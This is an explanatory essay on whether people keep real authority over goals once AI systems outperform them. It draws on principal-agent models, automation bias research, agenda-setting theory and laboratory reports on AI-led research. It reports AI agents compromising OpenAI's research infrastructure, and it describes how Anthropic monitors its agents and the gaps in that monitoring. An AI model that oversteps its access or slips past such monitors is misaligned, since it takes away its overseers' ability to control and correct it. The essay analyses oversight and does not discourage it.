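# Who sets a society's goals when AI is more capable than people

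## What it means to set a population's goals

A large group of people always has more aims than it has the money, time or attention to pursue. Some person or procedure has to decide which ones it takes up, such as whether a country builds railways or pays down its debt, or whether a city spends its spare money on parks or police. Political scientists, philosophers and students of organisations have long studied how people make these decisions, but until the recent rise of AI, most of them had little reason to ask whether people would keep making them. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026), an account of a university panel on AI, humans are for now "the decision-makers who set the agenda, form relationships, create culture", but AI may soon take over some of this.

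The companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to offer assurances about human control. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in the November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should leave people in control of what happens next. This is hard to disagree with, partly because it is unclear what being "in control" means. A mayor who signs whatever a machine drafts is in control in one sense. A pensioner whom machines look after very well may have everything she would have used control to get, even though she isn't in control in any ordinary sense.

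### A city with money to spend

For example, a city might have a large budget surplus and support for three ways to spend it: building housing, funding research at the local university and hospitals, and improving care for the old. The surplus would transform any one of these, but would make little difference if split among all three. The city's charter gives the final decision to its elected mayor, and the city also has an AI planner.

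The planner outperforms every official at forecasting, drafting and persuading. It predicts more accurately how a thousand new flats would affect rents, or how many hospital admissions a programme of home visits would prevent. Its budgets and by-laws have fewer gaps. Residents who discuss a proposal with the planner are convinced more often than residents who hear it from the mayor. The case does not assume that the planner is hostile or broken.

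### Agenda-setting and meaning-making

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and goals a group takes up, in what order and with which options. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who described the agenda as the list of subjects or problems to which government officials are paying attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that governments face far more problems than they have the attention and resources to handle, so only some are considered. Many issues reach the agenda but never lead to a policy.

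In Kingdon's account, an issue gets onto the agenda when three separate streams meet. People come to see a situation as a problem that government ought to deal with, experts have a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood. Kingdon called this usually brief meeting a policy window. In the city, housing might reach the mayor because rents jumped last winter, the planning office already had a plan, and she faces an election next year. By the time she chooses among three priorities, somebody has already limited the list to those three, leaving out cleaning up the river and returning the money to taxpayers.

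Meaning-making is the shared work of interpreting events and saying what a group's efforts are for. In *Making Common Sense*, a report for the Center for Creative Leadership, Drath and Palus (1994) give the example of a walker who sees the sky darken and hears a distant rumble. She doesn't panic, because past experience and what other people have told her give her a framework for recognizing a thunderstorm. Groups also build frameworks, so that their members can agree about what is happening and plan together. On this view, people are always doing something already, and they need a framework that makes sense of their actions more than they need a push to act.

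Much of goal-setting happens through naming. Drath and Palus give the example of Thoreau, who called a certain kind of crime civil disobedience. After that, some people could do things they would not have done before. The city's officials might describe spending on the old as a debt to the generation that built the place, or as a cost to keep down. The forecasts and the budget line could be the same either way.

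Meaning-making and decision-making are separate tasks, even when one person does both. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) lists them separately among a leader's tasks in a crisis. After deciding, a leader still has to give an authoritative account of what is happening, why, and what needs to be done. If she fails, people will neither understand nor respect the decision, and rivals with a different account will limit what she can do. Drath and Palus describe a less combative process, in which everyone in the group takes part and a gifted leader mostly puts into words what people already have in mind.

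Mayors are a well-studied case. *Meaning making by public leaders in times of crisis* (Jong, 2017) analysed 94 cases from interviews with Dutch mayors who had lived through crises between 1979 and 2014, and identified four roles: mourner-in-chief, orchestrator, advocate and "buddy". Which role a mayor took depended on how hard the event had hit the community and how far people held the mayor politically responsible. These are the mayors' own perceptions, so they call for some caution, but press and social media coverage points the same way. *Crisis leadership by mayors* (Jong, Dückers and van der Velden, 2016) examined how 54 Dutch mayors fared in that coverage after the crash of Flight MH17, which had 193 Dutch passengers on board, and found that speaking at memorials and attending community events counted as the bare minimum.

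### The right to decide, and the power to

The mayor in the example has the right to allocate the surplus, but she may not control where it goes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Often, different people hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the company's divisions. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

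This explanation depends mainly on information. Aghion and Tirole, who also build a mathematical model of it, consider a principal and an agent who acts for her. The principal can always overrule the agent, but she will hold back if the agent knows much more than she does and their aims don't conflict too badly, because she would probably choose something worse. She will also hold back if she has too many decisions to make, because she has no time to learn about each one, and she ends up approving many projects that are not the best ones for her. So although the charter names the mayor as the one who decides, and she may strike out any line of the planner's budget, she signs it because she has four hundred pages to read before a vote on Thursday and the planner has been right more often than she has.

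Whether anyone *ought* to have this authority is a question of legitimacy. *Legitimacy* is what makes authority rightful or, as sociologists use the word, accepted as rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological use to Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people living under it believe in it. They may believe in it because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in the rulers, or because they trust its legality. Philosophers more often want a standard that belief alone cannot meet. Many distinguish a merely effective authority, which claims the right to rule and is obeyed enough to continue, from a legitimate one, which has that right.

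The two usages can give different answers about the same city. If the residents came to trust the planner more than any politician, the planner would have gained legitimacy in Weber's sense, but a philosopher could still ask what entitles it to rule. The political theorist David Beetham takes a position between the two, holding that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough.

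### Four things that "humans stay in charge" can mean

With these terms in hand, the assurance that humans will stay in charge of AI comes apart into four claims:

1. People hold the formal right to decide.
2. People actually decide.
3. People are the source of the goals, whoever works out the plan.
4. People benefit from the result.

Any one of the four can hold while the other three fail. In a well-run city today they mostly go together, which is probably why public statements seldom separate them. For example, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman opposed a gradual handover of control to AI and said people should keep the ability to make decisions and shape their own future, which touches at least two of the four.

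Suppose the company that supplied the planner has biased its scoring towards research parks, a business in which the company has a stake. The planner recommends a research park, and the mayor, who cannot tell good advice from bad, approves it. She still has the formal right to decide, but that is all she and the residents have. The supplier chose the aim and settled the decision before it reached her, and the profit goes to neither her nor the residents. Aghion and Tirole describe the same problem between people, in which a subordinate recommends the project that brings him better career prospects or less work.

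In the years before the planner, a budget officer would have decided the budget if the mayor and council always approved his proposals without question. This would be true even if he had no formal right to allocate anything, applied priorities that a council had set decades earlier, and lived two towns away, so that he gained nothing from better housing or care. Conversely, an AI system could hold the formal right while residents decided. A charter might give the planner signing power but require it to sign whatever an assembly of residents voted for.

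A person's goal can still direct others after she has lost every other kind of control. A benefactor who died a century ago left her fortune to house the city's retired sailors, and her trustees still house sailors, though she holds no office, makes no decisions and gets nothing out of it. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, describe something closer to a planner, an AI system that allocates resources in a health service. People would have to specify its goals correctly. The system might then allocate resources more fairly and efficiently than people can, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold imagine this going much further, with machines so good at steering people away from bad behaviour that we "don't notice the fences". They also mention King Midas, who chose his own goal and found that it turned his food to gold.

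People might also keep the benefits of AI without directing the economy. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, gives its author's own views, not the company's. It describes a firm whose AI systems do nearly everything better than human competitors, so that human managers and owners only slow it down and have every incentive to give up control. If that happened across the world economy, people would no longer direct it. The essay leaves open what would come next, but one possibility is that the machines hold humans in high regard and people live very well off the machines' labour. Altman, quoted in Business Today, compares this sort of life to a Labrador's and does not want it.

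The word "people" is ambiguous in all four claims. If a dozen engineers at the supplier set the planner's goals, it would still be true that people had set them.

### How much of this is already here

By the end of November 2026, AI systems were doing some research-grade technical work with very little help. In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer runs, for eight computational tasks. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the model proposed a design, received feedback from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the results improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. On 30 November Anthropic added that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop a new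 algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major standards. Both reports were Anthropic's accounts of its own models. Frontier systems had also found so many critical vulnerabilities in the internet's core infrastructure that, according to the OpenAI lecture, some people were calling the month they were disclosed "Black October". Anthropic also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable models, which suggests that models were already contributing to such research.

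The evidence is thinner for anything that resembles the mayor's problem. There is no automated evaluator, like the one used for the quantum circuits, for a choice between housing and care for the old. Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, said on a panel covered by the Harvard Gazette that language models are "born anew in every context window", meaning the amount of text a model can process at one time. They have vast background knowledge but don't accumulate experience of their own. Ken Archer of Microsoft, on the same panel, thought that the most advanced models still struggle to adapt to a frustrating and imperfect world. Both men were giving practitioners' opinions, and neither offered a test result. The laboratories also have no agreed yardstick. Altman and Brockman propose one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside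 other evaluations. A good perplexity score would not show that a model's advice on home care is sound. They also write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which would make it harder for a mayor to check the planner's work.

The planner already exists in part, since some AI systems beat the published state of the art on some tasks with a clear score and keep working without a person in the loop. A single system that is better than every official at forecasting, drafting and persuading, across everything a city does, is a supposition about further progress, as is a world in which people keep only the benefits. The gap between formal and real authority can arise without any of this. Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, and their argument requires only a principal who is busy and knows less than her adviser. A fairly ordinary AI system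 could put a mayor in that position.

Suppose a city's mayor has a fully capable AI planner. It is better than anyone in city hall at estimating rents, waiting lists, hospital admissions and the odds that residents will back a plan. People disagree about whether it can also estimate how much an easier last decade for a man of eighty should weigh against a first flat for a young couple. The mayor has a budget surplus, three priorities and the planner's recommendation. If the planner is better at estimating everything that anyone can estimate, what is left for her and the residents to decide, and should they be the ones to decide it?

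## Setting ends while AI chooses the means

A common answer is that people should choose the goals and leave AI to work out how to reach them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a simple version in which a person gives a system an end goal and some constraints, and the system finds the means. In one example, a passenger tells a driverless taxi her destination. Nobody would use the service if they had to specify every turn as well. In the city with the surplus, the mayor and residents would decide to spend the money on care for the old, and the planner would decide how many nurses to hire and where to send them.

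Philosophers call something a person pursues for its own sake a *final end*, and something she wants only because it leads to something else a means. A bus ticket is a means, while an old man's comfort in his last years is a final end for most people who care about him. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, doesn't ask whether he should heal. If Aristotle was right, the residents could hand all the deliberating to the planner and the city's goals would still be theirs.

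The proposal depends on three premises:

1. People can state their ends before they know the means.
2. Choosing the means leaves the ends as they were.
3. The people who set the ends can tell whether the result served them.

All of these hold for the taxi. The passenger knows the address before she gets in, the address stays the same whichever road the car takes, and when the car stops she can look out of the window to see whether she has arrived.

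### Stating the goal first

Some research is like the taxi ride. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, its staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The staff set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the model only has to find the means. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

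The American pragmatist John Dewey argued in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people form most of their aims while they are already doing things, usually because something has gone wrong. He called such an aim an "end-in-view". People revise it, like a hypothesis, as they learn what achieving it would take and what else would follow.

Suppose the mayor announces that nobody over eighty should have to leave home. The planner reports that this would take all of this year's surplus and half of next year's, mostly for a few hundred people who need someone in the house at night. A sensible mayor would reconsider. She might decide that she wanted old people to stay near their families, and that a small shared house two streets away would do. She could hardly have discovered this by examining her values before she knew the cost.

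A defender of the proposal can reply that she should state a goal, look at the plan, revise the goal and repeat. This is good advice, and it preserves much of the premise. But her goals then depend on what the planner tells her is possible, what it says she would have to give up, and how it presents the options. Even the order in which a group votes on options can change which one wins.

The mayor could also let the planner revise the goal. Chai and Railton point out that people currently supply most AI systems' goals from outside, while the systems form only sub-goals and plans. Agency doesn't require this arrangement. Humans and other animals also change their end goals, and an agent with more hard-wired responses is less able to adapt when circumstances change. If a bad flu winter arrives while the council is in recess, the planner may do something stupid by keeping last year's goal, but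 if it adjusts the goal, it has started setting ends.

### What the details decide

Dewey borrowed a story from Charles Lamb to show what goes wrong when people value an end apart from its means. A house burns down with some pigs inside. The owners touch the scorched pigs, lick their fingers and discover that they like roast pork. Whenever they want pork after that, they put pigs in a house and burn it down. Dewey thought there would be nothing absurd about this if an end had the same value whatever it took to reach it.

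The roast pork shows that means can have bad side effects. A defender of the proposal can easily accept this, because the residents can tell the planner to take the house into account. Henry Richardson, a philosopher at Georgetown University, raised a harder problem in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Many final ends are too vague to act on until somebody *specifies* them, which means replacing a general end with a narrower one that adds detail about who, when, where or how, so that reaching the narrower end counts as a way of reaching the general one. Specifying an end is a way of reasoning about ends, and Aristotle's doctor does it whenever he has to decide whether health, for a frail patient, means living longer or taking fewer pills.

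"Good care for the old" is an end of this kind. Suppose the surplus pays for a thousand hours of home visits a day. The planner could send a nurse to four thousand people for fifteen minutes each, or to a thousand people for an hour. If it scores plans by the hospital admissions they prevent, it may well choose the short visits, since a nurse can check a dressing and count pills in fifteen minutes. A widower who sees nobody else all day would choose the hour. Both plans are good care, but the second is meant to keep people company as well as safe, and nobody in the city voted on whether care should include company.

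The residents could add a constraint, such as requiring every visit to leave time to talk. Constraints help, and Chai and Railton include them in their version of the proposal. But "time to talk" is also vague. Somebody has to decide whether five minutes is enough and whether a video call counts, and the planner makes thousands of such decisions a year.

Richardson drew a political conclusion from this in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). He argued that legislatures routinely pass laws with vague aims, so the agencies that carry them out end up deciding much of what the aims are. He wanted citizens to take part in that work, because officials who do it alone may come to dominate them. He also objected to settling such questions by adding up costs and benefits at fixed weights, because intelligent people change what they want as they deliberate, an objection that also applies to a planner that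 maximises a fixed score.

How much this matters depends on how vague the end is and how much people care about the differences. The planner can choose the software that schedules the nurses' rounds without deciding what care is for, but it can't choose the length of a visit without deciding that. So the second premise is false as a general claim, though it is close enough to true for many ordinary tasks, which may be why the division between ends and means feels natural.

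### Telling whether it worked

At the end of the year, the planner reports that hospital admissions among people over eighty have fallen by a tenth. The mayor can check the count, but she will find it harder to check whether the visits or a mild winter caused the drop, and harder still to check whether another plan would have made the old people happier.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority applies to the mayor's signature. They also distinguish *hard* information, which the other party can verify immediately and without effort, from *soft* information, which she can't verify and has to treat as a suggestion. The nurses' wage bill is hard information, while the claim that "this was the best use of the money" is soft.

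They also contrast their model with ordinary monitoring. A tax inspector knows in advance what a wrong action looks like, and taxpayers behave better when he looks harder. The mayor doesn't know this in advance, so she would have to study the options well enough to know which one she would have chosen, which is close to doing the planner's job.

People who work with AI agents all day can also lose track of what they are doing. In staff comments that Anthropic published, an employee who builds these systems described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark.

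### How often the adviser decides

With Aghion and Tirole's model, one can work out how much control the mayor has left. A principal and an agent face several projects that look alike at first, and at least one of them is bad enough for each party that neither would choose blindly. The principal studies the projects. With probability *E* she learns what all of them are worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns what they are worth with probability *e*. A principal who is informed picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth a share α of *B* to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the agent's interests agree with hers. Before subtracting the cost of her own time, the principal can expect

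*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

and the agent decides in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

Suppose the mayor fully understands one budget in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the planner almost always does (*e* = 0.99). The planner then decides 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, of the budgets. If α is 0.8, the mayor gets 0.1*B* + 0.891 × 0.8*B*, or 0.81*B*. If α is 0.3, she gets 0.37*B*. Her working day looks the same in both cases, because she signs the same number of budgets and the planner decides the same share of them.

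The table also includes a mayor who studies half of the budgets and one who has given the planner the formal right to decide, so the planner's choice stands whenever the planner is informed.

| | α = 0.8 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the right, studies one budget in ten | 0.81*B* | 0.37*B* |
| Keeps the right, studies half | 0.90*B* | 0.65*B* |
| Gives up the right, studies one in ten | 0.79*B* | 0.30*B* |

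A mayor who rarely reads the budgets loses very little by giving up the right to decide. That right matters only when both parties are informed and want different things, so her loss is *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, about 0.02*B* in one column and 0.07*B* in the other. If she never reads anything, *E* is zero and she loses nothing. In this case, a law requiring a human signature on every decision would add no control unless it also gave somebody the time and knowledge to refuse.

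A more competent planner would hardly help her either. With α at 0.3, a planner that always finds the best options (*e* = 1) still leaves her with 0.37*B*. She would gain much more from a planner whose interests were closer to hers, or from reading more.

Reading very little may still be rational for the principal. In the model, each unit by which her extra attention raises *E* brings her a benefit of (1 − α*e*)*B*. This is 0.21*B* when α is 0.8 and 0.70*B* when α is 0.3, so a principal with an able and trustworthy agent does well to spend her time elsewhere. Aghion and Tirole add that she will check even less when the decision is urgent. If their interests agree closely enough and time is short enough, she signs without reading anything.

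But the mayor has to know α. Aghion and Tirole assume that both parties know it. A mayor who believes α is 0.8 when it is 0.3 will read far too little. Each budget may look fine to her when she signs it, and she will have few chances to discover her mistake because she reads so little.

A boss has a reason to give up the right to overrule a human subordinate, who works harder at finding good projects when he can't be overruled. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a main benefit of delegation. An AI planner probably doesn't search less thoroughly because the mayor rejected its last proposal. If so, she doesn't have this reason to give up the right and may as well keep it.

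She can also use the right without mastering the budget. Aghion and Tirole note an exception to rubber-stamping, for cases where one of the live options would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. She can then refuse to sign until the agent proves that his proposal isn't that one. The mayor may be unable to find the best care plan and still insist on proof that the plan keeps the only night clinic open. This works only if the proof is hard information. Another arrangement lets the agent go ahead without approval while the principal keeps a costly power to stop him, which suits a programme of home visits better than the demolition of a street. (The off-switch game, a later model, asks when a machine should let a person stop it.)

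### When people check a machine's advice

Experiments suggest that taking advice can make a principal worse at judging for herself, which never happens in Aghion and Tirole's model. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong because an automated system has given no warning, despite contrary evidence in plain view.

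In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. All the students had working gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag events, students who had it caught 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

Experts do better, but not by as much as one might hope. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell by almost half, from 82% to 45.5%, even though they were looking at the images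 themselves.

Checking everything more aggressively won't necessarily help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was the stronger party, adding a person tended to lower performance. People sometimes overruled the AI when it was right and deferred to it when it was wrong.

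These tasks had right answers, so the experimenters could score them. A radiologist reading a mammogram is trying to find any tumour, and the software is designed to do the same. In the model's terms, the experiments tell us about *E*, how often the person knows better, but not about α. A mayor who defers to the planner on rents will probably get better forecasts. But if she defers to it on whether an hour's company is worth more than three extra check-ups, there is no right answer that could show her she was wrong to defer.

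Knowledge of the subject seems to help people direct AI. Anthropic analyzed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the more a worker understands, the more good work the agent does. That is a reason for the city to keep some officials who know about care, even after the planner has become more capable than they are.

### Who picks the questions in an AI laboratory

The companies that build AI have gone further than any city in dividing work this way, and they have begun to publish figures about it. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people "still set our research priorities", choose which findings to follow up, and decide when to expand, halt or release a model. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work at a person's direction, including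 some that would take a skilled researcher days, so a person still chooses the question.

Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The scheme comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which calls it a best first attempt. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

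This is weaker evidence than it looks. "Stop this run and try the other one" is only eight words, while the code for either run may take thousands. A human research director also produces a tiny fraction of the words in her laboratory. OpenAI's figures on interventions are more informative. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But an automated classifier made these judgements, and some interventions may have been to fix a method rather than to change a goal.

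OpenAI's managers also used their power to halt or restrict work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that fall, so restricting one model hardly changed the total amount of training.

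Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, includes a different measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was at level 5.

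To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to judge how much of the company's work Claude was leading, which doesn't prove the results are wrong but is a reason to want a second opinion.

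At level 4, where Claude "leads", a person still writes the prompt, so the term doesn't mean that Claude decides where the research goes. The index records no work at level 5, but that doesn't show that people choose all the questions. To reach level 5, a system has to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. If Claude proposed the problem and a tired manager approved it, the index would still count a person in the loop, and the work would not be at level 5.

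Anthropic wrote in June that people supply the goal in engineering work but no longer need to supply the method, and that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Its example was an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

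In this work, choosing a goal is already hard to separate from choosing a method. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The scores show improvement between models on the same test, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

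Anthropic also describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of such next steps. If so, Dewey's point applies to the laboratory as well as the city. A researcher may set the question on Monday and let an agent choose the next forty steps. By Friday the project may be about something else, though she can still truthfully say that she set its direction.

People see only a small part of what the agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. Researchers also supervise their own agents. The monitoring systems look for dangerous behaviour and were not meant to catch an agent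 that works diligently on a question nobody would have chosen.

Outsiders can check little of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The best exception so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier at "well specified tasks", those for which someone has already stated the goal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly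 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics to track, among other things, whether people's ability to oversee this research keeps up with its speed. Aghion and Tirole suggested finding out who holds real authority in an organisation by asking people, looking at whom decisions benefit, noticing whom others try to win over, and counting how often the boss overrules her subordinates. Neither the 26% nor OpenAI's token shares record who first suggested a line of research, or how often a manager rejected an agent's suggestion. Aghion and Tirole warned that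 even a count of rejections needs careful interpretation, because a subordinate who knows that his favourite project will be rejected may never propose it.

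## Control over what gets decided

Similarly, voters can look up how their council voted on housing, but they can't learn from the minutes why it never voted on cleaning up the river.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl included control of the agenda among five requirements for democracy. The people alone should decide "how matters are to be placed" on the agenda, as quoted in Carpenter's *Agenda Democracy* (2023). The other four requirements are inclusion, effective participation, enlightened understanding, and equal votes at the decisive stage.

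The word "how" leaves some room for delegation. The residents could let the planner propose three uses for the surplus, as long as they could change the rules it follows or give the job to someone else. But if nobody can change what the planner puts on the ballot, the city fails Dahl's test, even if everybody votes and every vote counts the same.

A short agenda can be democratic. Carpenter points out that people may be better off when their representatives concentrate on a few issues. He suggests asking how far the agenda is from the one people want, how long such gaps last, and whether people whose issues are left out can get them added.

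### Keeping a question from coming up

Suppose a paint factory employs a tenth of the city and drains its waste into the river. No councillor has ever proposed a clean-up, because they all expect the factory to leave if they do. A researcher who studied only the council's votes would miss the factory's influence.

In a 1962 criticism of Dahl's earlier work, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power when they win a decision, but also when they keep public debate to issues that can't hurt them. They called the latter the second face of power. Steven Lukes later added a third, power over what people want. E. E. Schattschneider had already seen something like the second face in the segregated American South, where the regime kept race relations out of politics. People rarely start a fight when they are sure of severe punishment, so their silence can look like agreement.

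It is hard to gather evidence about decisions that nobody made. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control with a more general bias in how a community works, and that their approach did little to help the empirical study of power. In the city, the factory's owner exercises covert control if he or she phones the mayor, and residents who find out can vote the mayor out. The bias is more general if the planner has excellent records of rents and hospital stays but none of water quality. It may then never suggest cleaning the river, although nobody wanted that result. Bachrach and Baratz would probably have counted both cases as power, since a passage of theirs on a FutureLearn course page covers people who create barriers to public debate "consciously or unconsciously".

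Researchers can solve part of the evidence problem by comparing an official agenda with a separate record of what people were asking for. Carpenter cites work that does this for the United States. In the early nineteenth century, Americans sent Congress antislavery petitions while its agenda on slavery stayed narrow. In the early twentieth, Black newspapers pressed civil rights questions that Congress did not take up. The method depends on people being free enough to petition or publish, so it works badly where they are most afraid to do so.

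### The order of the votes

Whoever sets the agenda can also influence the result when every option is on the list. Suppose the city's residents form three groups of equal size, and each group ranks housing (A), research (B) and care for the old (C) differently:

- Young families prefer A to B and B to C.
- People who work at the university prefer B to C and C to A.
- Pensioners prefer C to A and A to B.

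The families and pensioners outvote the university to choose A over B. The families and the university choose B over C, and the university and the pensioners choose C over A. Each option loses to one of the others, so whatever the city picks, two thirds of the residents would rather have had something else.

Many assemblies vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. The mayor can choose among three orders.

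| First vote | Second vote | Final winner | Final winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C: B wins | A against B | A | C |
| A against C: C wins | B against C | B | A |
| A against B: A wins | C against A | C | B |

When people simply vote for the option they like better, the one that enters last always wins. The mayor can therefore get whichever option she wants without voting, by choosing which one enters last.

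Voters who know each other's rankings can get a better result by looking ahead. When A faces B first, the families can see that A would go on to lose to C, the option they like least, so they do better to vote for B in the first vote, and B then beats C. If all three groups look ahead in this way, the winner under each order changes, as the last column shows. The mayor can still get any of the three options, but she has to choose a different order.

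All of this depends on the majority preferences forming a circle. If the pensioners preferred B to A, research would beat both other options and win whatever the order of the votes.

An agenda setter can also change what an option contains. Carpenter retells the case of Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York when state legislatures chose senators. A constitutional amendment to have the public elect senators was gaining support. Depew added federal enforcement of voting rights to it, which Southern senators would not accept, and the amendment lost momentum. The political scientist William Riker treated this as a classic piece of manipulation, but the same motion is also consistent with Depew sincerely trying to widen the agenda by bringing race into a debate that had left it out.

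### Dividing the money

The city could also split the surplus. Suppose it has 90 million to spend, and each group cares only about how much its own programme gets. The council starts with an equal division, and somebody proposes three changes, one after another.

| | Housing | Research | Care | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 45 | 45 | 0 | families and university |
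| Second change | 80 | 0 | 10 | families and pensioners |
| Third change | 20 | 20 | 20 | university and pensioners |

Every change passes by two to one. By the end, every programme has less than it started with, and 30 million is left over for whatever the proposer had in mind.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, under three conditions, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) put the theorem in words in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The options must differ along at least two dimensions, such as spending on housing and spending on care. Each voter must have an ideal point and prefer whatever is closer to it. Every option must lose a majority vote to at least one other, which is almost always true with two or more dimensions.

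*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. The preferences must be continuous, and no two people's may coincide locally. A setter can then reach virtually any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some available alternative, as happened in the city's third vote.

To use the theorem, a setter has to know what every voter wants. The voters have to vote honestly each time, even when they barely prefer one option. The setter also needs to be free to make as many proposals as she likes, in any order. McKelvey recognised most of these limits.

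Feld and colleagues point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally makes the final vote a choice between the surviving proposal and the status quo. If the status quo were the equal division, the plan with 20 million for each programme would lose unanimously. Even without that rule, moving a group away from the centre of opinion usually takes an impractically long series of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one extreme to another. Moving it towards the centre is much easier. They measure the difficulty by the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. The smaller the yolk, the less freedom the agenda setter has. This probably helps explain why real councils don't change course as erratically as the theorem might lead one to expect.

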